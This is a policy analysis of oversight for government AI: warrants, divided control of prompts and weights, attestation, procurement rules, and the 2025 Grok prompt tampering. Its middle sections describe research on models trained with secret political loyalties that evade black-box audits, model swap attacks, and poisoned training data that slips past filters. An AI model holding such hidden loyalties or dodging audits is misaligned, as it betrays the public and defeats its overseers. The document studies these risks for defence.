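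For individual orders in the United States, the charge is hard to sustain in its simple form. A narrower charge, that judges catch badly supported requests but not dishonest ones, is easier to defend. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved all four applications, because judges who hear only from the government can't easily spot what it has left out. The 2024 law now requires applicants to certify that an application is accurate and complete, and to include evidence in the target's favor.

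The British evidence is thinner. Ministers alone approved 2,795 interception warrants in 2014, before the double lock, and the total under it in 2024 was 3,058. Judicial approval hasn't made interception rare, but these totals don't show whether applications improved.

Four other tests would be better. Outside lawyers with security clearance could compare a random sample of drafts with the final versions and grade whether each change narrowed the surveillance or only tidied the wording. A second judge could decide a sample of cases without knowing the first judge's answer. With the senior judge's consent, officials could test judges with flawed fake applications, as an agency might test its own approvers, and hide some of the flaws by leaving out facts. Agencies could also record which requests their own lawyers stop, and why. If the prospect of review deters bad requests, those records should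 include many that the lawyers expected a judge to refuse.

### Live face recognition in Europe

The European Union requires outside approval for one police use of AI. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, except for three purposes. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions.

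Each use needs prior authorization from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The court or authority must find, on objective evidence, that the use is necessary and proportionate, and the use must be limited to the time, place and people strictly required. In an urgent case, police can start without authorization but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the application is refused, police must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

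The AI Act's list of purposes protects protest organizers at least as much as the judge does. A European judge can't approve live face recognition just to find out who attended a rally, whereas a minister under the double lock can argue that almost any target bears on national security. But the act has two large gaps. It doesn't cover systems used exclusively for national security, and police who film the rally and search the footage later fall under a separate rule. That rule allows them 48 hours to seek authorization, and the EU has postponed it to December 2027.

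### Which AI actions would need a warrant

Where the law requires a warrant, using AI doesn't remove the requirement. An AI agent needs the same warrant to intercept phone calls as an officer does. Warrant requirements leave a gap when the government analyzes data it already holds or can buy. An official who wants to merge tax, immigration and location records to list protest organizers may not need to intercept anything.

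The argument over Section 702 searches is about the same gap. The agencies have already collected the messages lawfully, but the two sides disagree about whether searching them for a particular American is a separate intrusion that needs a judge's approval. More than 25 civil society groups say it is, and they also want Congress to stop the government from buying personal data that it would otherwise need a court order to get. The intelligence chiefs warn that delay in restoring the program would put lives at risk. That is mainly an argument for keeping the collection, and a much weaker one against requiring a warrant for searches that aren't urgent.

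The case for requiring a warrant is strongest when a government AI system combines several agencies' records about named people, identifies people in a crowd, breaks into devices, or selects people for investigation based on their political activity. AI makes all of these much cheaper, and the people affected usually can't object because they don't know it is happening. The case is weaker for processing benefit claims, because claimants learn the result and can appeal. Judges are poorly suited to approve strikes in a war, because they know less than the officers involved and often have no time to review each strike.

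The rule should depend on what the system does to people rather than on the technique it uses or where its data comes from. If the rule covers only records the government collected itself, officials will buy the same records from a data broker.

### An act, a class of acts or a standing instruction

A judge could approve a single act, such as one search about one organizer. This is the closest equivalent to an individual FISA order, and it gives the judge a specific person and specific evidence to consider. A judge could also approve a class of acts, as Britain does with large datasets. In 2024 the commissioners there approved 89 warrants covering classes of dataset and 69 covering specific ones.

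A judge could instead approve a standing instruction, such as an agency's order that an AI system compare tax and immigration records every night and open a file on anyone whose records disagree. One approval would cover every future file, including those of people the judge has never heard of. Section 702 is similar in that a court approves general rules and officials apply them to individuals. The FBI's 278,000 improper searches suggest that officials may not follow those rules.

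It would be safer if a judge approved the standing instruction and the agency also needed a separate warrant before looking closely at, or acting against, a named person. Supporters of a warrant for Section 702 searches want much the same thing, with one approval for the program and another for searching for an American's communications. Judges wouldn't have to review the nightly comparison, which may flag thousands of harmless typing errors, but the official would need their approval to single out the organizers.

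Like the credential in multi-party authorization, the judge's approval should hold only for the exact text of the instruction. It should also be limited to the same data and model version, and expire, as a Section 702 certification does after a year. The judge also needs to see results. The surveillance court reviews both the wording of an agency's rules and reports of how the agency has followed them, and can limit or end the authority if it isn't satisfied. A judge supervising an AI system could ask for a random sample of the files the system opened and a count of the people affected, with their political affiliations where known, because an instruction with neutral wording might still flag mostly the opposition.

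### Decisions in seconds

British commissioners considered about 6,100 interception and hacking applications in 2024, and an AI agent might generate that many in an afternoon. The American court would face a similar problem even without AI if Section 702 ended and the government sought an individual order for every current target. It would have to assess about 577 times as many targets as it did in 2025. Many of the applications would fail, because the test for an individual order is stricter. Program approval exists largely because case-by-case approval can't handle such numbers.

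Forethought expects that judicial review may eventually have to run at machine speed, and says it has no great answer for how that could work. It suggests training judges to use AI and giving courts custom tools. An AI assistant could help a judge find contradictions in a long application, but if it runs on the same model as the agency's AI agent, it may miss the same things.

Emergency approval is an alternative that lets the system act immediately and a judge review the action later, but the existing deadlines are too long for AI. A system could identify everyone at a rally within the 24 hours that the EU allows, and an agency could act on the list within the seven days that FISA allows. Deleting the data afterward wouldn't free anyone who had been arrested, and officers could still remember the names.

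An emergency rule for AI should therefore limit both what the system can do before a judge decides and how long it can do it. The rule might let an agency preserve phone records that a company is about to delete, but not read them, and it might cap the number of people affected. Judging by the British figures, officials will probably use any urgent route often, so the limits need to be tolerable even when nearly a fifth of requests use it.

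### Who argues against the government

Applications for secret surveillance, unlike ordinary trials, have only one side. The American court can appoint an amicus curiae, an outside adviser with expertise in privacy, intelligence or technology, who may argue for protecting privacy. The law calls for one mainly when a case raises a new or significant legal question, and even then the court can decide that an adviser isn't appropriate. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, the courts have to name every adviser and count the times they decide that one isn't appropriate. Since 2024 the court has been able to appoint more than one adviser in a case.

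Communications companies can also oppose the government before the court by challenging a Section 702 directive. An AI developer might do the same if the government ordered it to change a model. But if the agency runs the model on its own computers, no outsider receives an order to challenge.

For government AI, the court should have a permanent adviser with security clearance and access to the system. A judge approving a wiretap can't know in advance what the target will say, but the adviser could run an AI instruction on old records and show the judge whom it would have flagged. In the protest case, if the official described the purpose as fraud detection, the adviser could point out that the instruction flags the organizers but skips most other people with the same discrepancies in their records. These tests need an expert and would be wasteful for every routine request, but they are justified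 for a standing instruction that affects thousands of people.

### Flagging suspicious activity to a court

All these procedures depend on an official asking for approval. Forethought also proposes software that would automatically flag suspicious AI behavior to an outside body, ideally one like the surveillance court or a congressional committee. It argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they create records automatically and often write out their reasoning, which other AI systems can check. The records are the stronger part of this argument, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what led it to act.

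Agencies already have to report to the surveillance court every violation of the Section 702 rules that they identify, and the court can order remedies, such as deleting data. But people usually find those violations weeks or months later. Automatic flags could reach the court while the official's agent is still merging the records.

False alarms are the main practical difficulty. Suppose 100,000 government agents each take 100 actions a day, or 10 million in total, and ten of those actions are abuses. If the software catches nine of them but also flags one harmless action in 1,000, the court gets about 10,000 flags a day, and fewer than one in 1,000 is an abuse. Eleven judges who also have ordinary court duties can't read that many. Staff would have to sort the flags first, and the software should look for a few specific things, such as a search outside the approved purpose or a sudden run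 of queries about one political group.

The court would also need the power to act on alerts. American federal courts generally decide cases that somebody brings to them, so a judge who opened an inquiry because of an alert might face a constitutional challenge. This is less of a problem if the agency already needs the court's approval to run the system, because the judge can treat the alert as evidence of a violation and suspend the approval. Alerts would then be most effective for standing instructions that a judge has already reviewed, and least effective against an official who never applied for approval. To catch that official, the software would have to monitor systems that no judge has approved, and the official's own agency must not be able to switch it off.

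## Dividing control of the model and its settings

Approving individual actions achieves little if one person can rewrite the system that carries them out. Suppose three officials and a judge have approved a standing instruction to compare tax and immigration records for signs of fraud. An administrator then adds one sentence to the system prompt, telling the model to treat protest organizers as a higher risk. The system prompt is the text that an AI system gets before every user's request, and it shapes all the system's answers. The approved instruction has not changed, but the system now opens different files. The administrator could also tell the model to leave awkward facts out of the summaries that approvers read.

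### Six points of control

There are at least six places where someone can change what a government AI system does. Who controls each one depends on the contract, so the table lists common arrangements.

| Point of control | Who usually holds it | How to split it |
|---|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) | The vendor, though an agency may fine-tune a model itself | Separate teams handle data, training and testing, and a second person reviews all code |
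| Model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | The vendor, or the cloud host if the model runs on a government network | The host stores the weights, and outsiders keep a digital fingerprint of them |
| System prompt | The vendor for ready-made products, an agency administrator for the agency's own | Two people approve each change, one of them from outside the administrator's office |
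| Access permissions | An agency administrator | One office grants permissions and another reviews them |
| Connected tools and data | The officials responsible for each database or tool | Each official keeps a separate credential, and nobody has a master key |
| Off switch | Whoever runs the computers | Any of several people can stop the system alone, but restarting it takes more than one |

Political appointees seldom control the model or its settings directly, but they can give orders to the administrator who does and replace one who refuses. Dividing control within a single agency therefore has the same weakness as requiring approval from three people who share a boss. The vendor and the cloud host are outside the agency, so they are harder to replace quickly.

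How much control the vendor keeps depends on where the model runs. If the agency sends requests to the vendor's servers, the vendor can cut off the agency's access. On a classified network, the vendor may have almost no control. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into its models, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had a reason to stress how little it could do, because it was contesting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, and Newsday reported that the statement was meant to rebut that label. If the filing is accurate, though, Anthropic controls the training of those models and the government controls nearly everything else, so a safeguard that relies on the vendor to notice misuse would not work in that deployment.

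Forethought recommends that autonomous weapons have a remote off switch, hard-coded so that it works even if the model doesn't behave as its developers intended. But an official could misuse an off switch to shut down an electoral commission's AI system in the week of an election without having to rewrite it, so the commission should hold that switch itself.

### A change to Grok at 3:15 in the morning

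Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's system prompt without authorization, according to an xAI post reproduced by Neowin. Grok then started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the company reversed the change but did not say who was responsible.

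The person who changed xAI's prompt needed only the ability to edit some text, and could do it without access to the weights or a training run. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but this person got around it.

IT-Online quotes three promises from the company. xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It would also set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had already blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

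xAI's published prompts proved unreliable within two months. In July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed a system prompt that included a line telling Grok not to be afraid to offend politically correct people. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this line was missing from the history of published prompts, and said xAI's practice of updating them by hand was inadequate.

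People noticed the change in May because Grok's answers were public and absurd. The public doesn't see the output of a system that ranks enforcement cases, and if someone told it to move certain people up a few places, the list would still look normal.

### Reviewing and depositing prompts

A better arrangement is for the AI system to load its prompt only from a store that rejects any new version without two people's digital signatures. Then an administrator can't skip review by editing the live copy. The same store could publish each version automatically, as Willison recommended for Grok.

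Of the eight developers covered by the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only Anthropic and xAI published their system prompts. Anthropic's published prompts cover its own website and mobile apps, not the interface other organizations use to build on its models. An agency that uses this interface typically writes its own system prompt, so it would have to publish that prompt itself.

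Some prompts should stay secret. A published fraud-detection prompt, for example, would teach people how to avoid detection. The agency can instead put each version in escrow with an outside body, which can later compare it with the prompt the system ran. Similarly, developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI include the system prompt in a report to regulators.

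### Proving which model is running

A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. If anyone changes even one of a model's weights, the hash changes too. Forethought suggests calculating the hash right after training, saving it in several safe places and checking it regularly. These checks would reveal what *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls a model swap attack, in which someone trains a corrupted model separately and substitutes it for the approved one. But if the agency calculates the hash itself, it could report the old hash while running the new model.

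Remote attestation makes that kind of lie much harder. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates even from the people who run the machine. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes how it could work at a public agency that uses AI to help score grant proposals:

1. An auditor sends the computer a random number, so that the agency can't reuse an old report.
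2. The chip calculates a hash of the software and settings in the isolated area, and signs it together with the random number, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. The auditor checks the signature and the number, and compares the hash with that of the approved version.

Each score then comes with a signed record that links it to the proposal, the model and the scoring rules, which applicants never see. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) limits the added computation by hashing the weights only once, at startup, and covering a whole batch of answers with one attestation. In the scheme in *Attestable Audits* (2025), the isolated area also loads a model only if its hash matches that of the model auditors tested. A similar check could enforce a judge's approval of one model version.

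Bicakci stresses that attestation shows the right system ran, not that its decision was good. If the approved prompt targeted protest organizers from the start, the auditor would still find a perfect match. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, adds that attestation requires trusting the chip maker's keys and firmware, and proposes a mathematical proof instead. The provider publishes a commitment that fixes its weights, hidden prompts and settings while keeping them secret. After each answer, software checks random samples of the computation against the commitment without revealing its contents. If half of the computation is wrong, each check has a one-in-two chance of finding an error, so ten checks would all miss about once in 1,000 times. Song's standard version uses 315 checks, because a dishonest provider could keep generating proofs until one passed.

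Song's test would detect a substituted system prompt, so it suits a case like Grok's. Small edits to an answer are harder to catch. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens (words or parts of words) in every answer and still pass. Changing a single name in a list of suspects may be enough to do harm. Lowering the limit to a tenth of the tokens requires about 6.6 times as much computation per proof. A proof already takes seven and a half minutes on a graphics processor for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Hardware attestation is more practical for now.

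### Auditing for hidden loyalties

A hash can't show whether a model was already loyal to somebody when the vendor delivered it. An auditor has to look for that in the model's behavior, its weights or its training data.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether prompting a model can expose a secret loyalty. They trained small models to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of suitable conversations, and almost never for other politicians. The researchers then tried five prompting methods, such as asking the model directly or writing the start of an answer for it to continue. All five failed every time unless the auditor knew which politician the model favored.

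When the auditor knew who the beneficiary was, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts on the three main models. Even these rates are useful, because an auditor can ask many times and needs only one clear admission. Government AI also has a fairly short list of likely beneficiaries, which might include the head of state, the agency head, the vendor's chief executive and a few foreign governments. Auditors should test for each by name. But when the researchers mixed the harmful examples with a much larger amount of ordinary training data, direct questions succeeded at most 3% of the time.

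Checking the training data was more effective. Another AI model rated how suspicious samples of the data looked, and even in the most diluted mix, one of the three examples with the highest rating was planted. But these numbers are very small, and a careful attacker might avoid detection. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack in which planted data got past an AI filter that had been given exact details of how the attack worked.

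A larger test gave mixed results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and had an AI agent investigate them. With ten guesses about each model, the agent was right in 35.5% of its investigations by default and in 58% with the best extra tool. That tool helped mostly with models that had learned the behavior from written descriptions. It made little difference for models that had learned from examples and then had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Someone planting a real loyalty would presumably choose the kind that is harder to find. The agent ran on a small model from 2025, so current ones may do better, but the models they have to investigate are also more capable.

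Passing an audit is therefore weak evidence that a model is loyal to the public, especially if the auditor could only send it prompts. Forethought wants auditors to see the weights, the training data, the training code and the history of changes to that code. It also wants the vendor's security to hold against the vendor's own senior executives, who can often override security controls, as Banerjee and Aarne note.

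### Buying from several providers

Buying critical systems from several providers limits the damage from a hidden loyalty that audits miss, but only if those providers don't all depend on the same AI developer. If three drone manufacturers used one developer's model, any loyalty hidden in it would be in all their drones. Models from different developers can also be used to check one another. A second vendor's model could rerun a sample of the fraud comparison, and investigators could look into any large difference between the two lists.

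Using several vendors' models protects against a disloyal vendor much better than against the customer. If one administrator pastes the same system prompt into three vendors' models, the only added protection is that one of the models might refuse, and the customer can then drop that vendor. After Anthropic insisted on limits to how the Pentagon could use Claude, the department labeled the company a supply chain risk and began removing Claude from its classified networks over six months. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing one model with another takes minutes, although retraining the staff who rely on it takes much longer. The threat, which other vendors presumably noticed, also went beyond lost defense work. Anthropic said that Defense Secretary Hegseth had implied that companies doing business with the military could no longer do business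 with Anthropic, and that he had no legal authority to require this.

### A single government project

A government could instead build the most advanced AI itself, in one project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it should exist. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks.) The proposal has seven features:

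- rules for reporting dangers quickly, with protection for staff who dissent;
- procedures for pausing development;
- a board with binding authority;
- internal auditors and a separate team that estimates risks;
- a division that tracks rival countries and plans for crises;
- research on verifying international agreements;
- limits on how far AI systems may automate the project's own research.

The board is the measure most relevant to divided control. It would consist of civilian technical experts, and Congress would give it legal power over the project. A supermajority would have to approve each major step, including using a new model inside the project and giving a model access to more systems or data. One suggested template is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. It has up to five members, who need Senate confirmation, and no more than three can belong to one party, but the president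 nominates them.

Stopping a training run would be much easier than starting one. Any worried member of the technical staff could halt a run through a designated colleague, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt, but a restart would need the board's approval.

The board would judge whether a model is technically safe, not what the government uses it for. A model that reliably obeyed the president could pass that test and still be dangerous if misused. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends planning for an attempted coup inside the project, with emergency shutdowns or military intervention as possible responses, but treats concentration of power in general as outside the paper's scope. Forethought objects to centralization partly because it could weaken audits. If there were only one leading project, outsiders might lack the skill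 to audit its models, and the AI systems the project used for its own audits might share any hidden loyalty in those models.

### Urgent repairs

Divided control also slows repairs. Suppose someone discovers on a Saturday night that a government AI agent reveals tax records when a user words a request in a certain way. The vendor must correct the model, the host must install the new weights, and two reviewers must approve any change to the prompt. The new weights no longer match the auditor's saved hash. The last loyalty audit is also out of date, because training that removes a flaw can also add a hidden behavior.

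The agency can avoid much of the delay by letting one person reduce what the system does, but not add to it. A duty officer could disconnect the tax database, switch the system off or go back to the last approved version, but could not install anything new. This won't always be enough, because the last approved version may have the same flaw, and an air defense unit can't leave its system off until Monday. For systems that must keep running, the agency needs reviewers on call at night, and preferably a second vendor's model that auditors have already tested.

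## Limits in White House memoranda and procurement rules

Most rules on how American civil servants use AI come from the executive branch itself. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issues them as memoranda, and agencies apply some of them to vendors through contracts. The rules cover testing and vendor disclosure in some detail but contain very little about what an official may tell an AI system to do.

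### How an OMB memorandum binds an agency

An OMB memorandum is an instruction from the president's staff to the heads of agencies, who follow it mainly because the president can dismiss most of them and because OMB strongly influences how much money the president requests for each agency.

M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), is the broadest of the AI memoranda. OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued it on 3 April 2025. It rests partly on the AI in Government Act of 2020, which required OMB to issue guidance of this kind. Each agency must publish a plan for complying with the memorandum every two years until 2036.

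A Chief AI Officer in each agency oversees compliance. OMB can ask for reports and hold periodic reviews, and an agency must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't meet the requirements. But M-25-21 creates no rights or obligations for the public, according to a footnote. A protest organizer whose name appeared on a government list couldn't sue over a breach of the memorandum and would have to find a law that the agency had broken.

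This arrangement can deal with an agency that has been too busy to test its software. It is much less useful if the White House wants the list, because the president appoints the director of OMB.

### What M-25-21 requires

M-25-21 sets its strictest rules for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain law enforcement uses are high-impact, including assessing the risk that individuals pose, monitoring social media and tracking people's locations. It presumes the same of limiting the reach of protected speech, screening immigrants, detecting benefit fraud and deciding who gets a federal job. If a law enforcement office used AI to draw up the list of protest organizers, that use would probably fall into more than one of these categories.

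Since April 2026 agencies have had to follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

- test the system before deploying it;
- write an impact assessment that covers its purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights;
- monitor it for harm and for changes in how staff use it;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe;
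- give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- let users and the public comment on it, where appropriate.

The impact assessment comes closest to requiring a second person's approval. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and then an official signs to accept the risk. The official must see the reviewer's comments but can ignore them. M-25-21 tells agencies to let officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level." That speeds up adoption, one of OMB's main aims, but leaves the decision to one person.

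M-25-21 doesn't ban any purpose. Suppose an enforcement office completes all seven practices for a system meant to find tax fraud, and an official then instructs the system to list the organizers of a protest. Under M-25-21, a significant change in a system's intended purpose counts as a significant modification, and the impact assessment must provide for a reassessment after one, so the new instruction would create a duty to reassess. But the agency has to make its monitoring traceable only "where possible," and M-25-21 doesn't require it to keep every instruction. Unless a periodic review caught the change, the reassessment would depend on the official reporting it voluntarily.

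### Exceptions and waivers

An agency can avoid some or all of the minimum practices in several ways.

| Exception | Who decides | Condition | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding that a presumed high-impact use isn't high-impact | An agency official, though the Chief AI Officer can overrule it | A written explanation | OMB on request, and the public through a summary |
| Waiver | The Chief AI Officer | A written finding that a practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, recertified every year | OMB within 30 days, and the public through a summary |
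| Pilot program | The Chief AI Officer | Limited scale and duration, with the practices applied where practicable | The agency, which tracks pilots centrally |
| National security system or intelligence agency | Nobody needs to | None | Nobody, under M-25-21 |

There are good reasons to allow waivers. After a hurricane, an agency might want to use a new model to sort rescue requests before it has finished testing the model, and people could die if a strict rule prevented this. The waiver procedure is also fairly demanding. The Chief AI Officer can't delegate the decision, has to base it on a risk assessment of that particular system, and can revoke the waiver at any time.

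The Chief AI Officer is not very independent, though. The agency head chooses this officer, whose duties include both promoting and policing the agency's use of AI.

The first exception may be easier to abuse than a waiver. The official who decides that a use isn't high-impact can be the same official who wants the system, and OMB sees the explanation only if it asks. The agency has to publish a summary, but only as far as law and government-wide policy allow.

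### When a hiring tool counts as high-impact

Much depends on what "principal basis" means. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised agencies that AI tools for evaluating job applicants are generally not high-impact. OPM took the same view of tools that write job announcements, check files before an offer or evaluate hiring statistics, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OPM acknowledged that employment decisions are on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses. But it reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the official's review justifies the decision, so the AI's output isn't a principal basis for it.

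A footnote in M-25-21 gives this reading some support, since it allows for AI to be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the result. OPM also had a practical reason for the memo. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact, which they didn't need to do.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that agencies won't have to apply the minimum practices to a tool that assesses candidates, summarizes their applications and makes recommendations. He told FedScoop that such a tool will obviously affect who gets the job.

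Anex-Ries has the better argument, mainly because independent review is hard to guarantee. If a tool ranks 500 applicants and an official carefully reads the top 20 files, nobody has reviewed the other 480. Automation bias may also affect how the official reads those 20.

Hiring tools could help one official direct government AI, because they influence who is in a position to obstruct a bad order. Suppose an appointee added a line to a hiring tool's system prompt telling it to prefer applicants who seemed personally loyal to the president. Within a few years, the agency might have few people left who would question the purpose of an order. Civil service law forbids political discrimination in most federal hiring, but rejected applicants would find it hard to prove unless someone tested or monitored the tool.

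### Purchasing rules and the vendor

OMB's two other memoranda deal with buying AI. M-25-22, issued the same day as M-25-21, directs agencies to put certain terms in their AI contracts, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. In M-25-21, Vought recommended terms that preserve the government's rights to its data, avoid dependence on one vendor and stop vendors from using the data to improve their commercial products without permission. M-25-22 also favors American AI and encourages agencies to ask for new disclosures when a vendor adds AI features. These provisions limit vendors but place no new limits on officials.

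The second purchasing memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), implements President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI." It applies to every large language model (LLM) that an agency buys, except those in national security systems. Contracts must address two principles. Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality requires it to be nonpartisan and bars its developer from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into its answers.

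A vendor that trained a model to secretly favor one political party would break the second principle, so M-26-04 addresses a small part of the problem of hidden loyalties. But the principle exempts judgments that the user asks for or can readily see. If an official told the model to rate one party's supporters as a higher fraud risk, the judgment would come from the user's prompt. The vendor would not have broken the principle, and M-26-04 doesn't address whether the official did anything wrong.

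M-26-04 requires agencies to ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model or its data, guides for users, and a way to complain about biased answers. The acceptable use policy usually lists what customers may not do with the model. An agency might therefore hold a policy that forbids political profiling, but M-26-04 has the agency collect the policy to assess the vendor and does not require the agency to follow it.

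Two smaller provisions of M-26-04 could be more useful. An agency can ask for the system prompts the vendor has written, and it must give its staff a way to report answers that break the principles. The agency could easily let staff report partisan instructions through the same channel, though the memorandum doesn't require that.

M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

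### "Any lawful Government purpose"

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government buy from, so a clause in those contracts can affect a large part of the federal market. On 6 March 2026 it released a draft AI clause, 552.239-7001. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes the Pentagon's break with Anthropic as background to the clause. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes," without the limits Anthropic insisted on.

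GSA's draft clause would have required vendors to license their systems "for any lawful Government purpose," according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). It would also have barred vendors from refusing to produce an output or analysis because of their own discretionary policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government*.

The case for licensing AI to the government for any lawful purpose is that voters elect the government but not AI companies. On this view, a company's executives shouldn't be able to veto a lawful use, especially when they could use the same power to favor a politician they like. Companies already sell the government trucks and spreadsheet software without deciding how it uses them.

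The case against the draft depends on how much "lawful" rules out. There is little American law specifically on government AI, and the agency's own lawyers would normally be the first to decide whether a use was legal. An official who wanted to merge tax, immigration and location records could get a legal opinion approving it, and the vendor would have to comply until a court disagreed. By then the agency might have opened the files. Unlike a spreadsheet, an AI model can refuse a task, and the draft would have stopped vendors from relying on their own policies when it did. If refusals are to be a safeguard, Congress would be better suited than a vendor to define them. Until it does, the vendor's policy may be the only text that forbids a particular use.

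The March draft also had provisions that could help an investigator. JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* describes a requirement that systems summarize their intermediate reasoning steps and show their sources and retrieval methods, so that officials could oversee the systems. Vendors would have had to report security incidents within 72 hours and preserve their logs, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

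### The June draft

Industry objected strongly, and GSA published a narrower version on 17 June. It dropped the license for any lawful purpose and limited use to the scope of the contract (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The government would also have had to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

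Limiting use to the contract's scope comes closer to restricting officials than anything in the OMB memoranda. If an agency buys a system to find errors in tax returns, using it to list protest organizers would go beyond the contract. But many agencies buy general-purpose assistants, and a contract for "AI support for the department's mission" covers almost anything. The vendor would also have to notice the misuse and be willing to complain about its customer.

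The June draft kept requirements for auditable reasoning and for preserving logs. The law firm PilieroMazza (2026) says the draft's audit logs would track activity without displaying government data. That protects taxpayers' details from the vendor's staff, but it may also hide what an investigator most needs to see. The March draft had counted prompts and system prompts as government data. If the June draft did too, the log would show that an official used the system and when, but investigators would have to get the instruction itself from the agency's own records.

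### The clause in force

GSA released the final clause at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause covers purchases of large language models and of chatbots, agents and office tools in which a language model is a material feature, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, another alert from Wiley. It does not cover risk-scoring software without a language model, even if its scores determine whom an agency investigates.

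Most of the "unbiased AI principles" wording is gone. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. It gives no sign that the license for any lawful purpose came back. It also does not mention auditable reasoning or preserved logs, so an agency that wants either should write it into its own order.

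Several of the final terms affect the balance of power between an official and a vendor. The clause overrides any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service. A vendor's ban on political profiling may survive, because it probably doesn't conflict with a clause that is mainly about protecting data. But the government can suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed a performance problem. The government can also test models for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government."

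Together, suspension and testing give an official a way to pressure a vendor. If a model declined to rank protest organizers by threat, the official could call the refusal ideological and suspend the model. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes experts with related worries. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Anex-Ries thought the clause left "a little bit of room" for an official to try to coerce a vendor, though less than the earlier drafts had.

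The clause also requires vendors to notify the government within seven days of a material change that significantly weakens a model's safety guardrails, and within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. This would help if a vendor weakened the guardrails without telling its customer, but it does little if an official asked for the change, because the notice goes back to the government. GSA could easily fix this by requiring vendors to send a copy to the agency's inspector general.

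The clause might stop a vendor from disclosing that an agency had seriously misused its model. It defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or what it is doing out of public view. The definition closely follows a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, had proposed for deciding which data to protect. Protecting these records makes it harder for foreign spies to learn from an agency's queries, but the definition would also cover evidence that an agency was profiling protesters.

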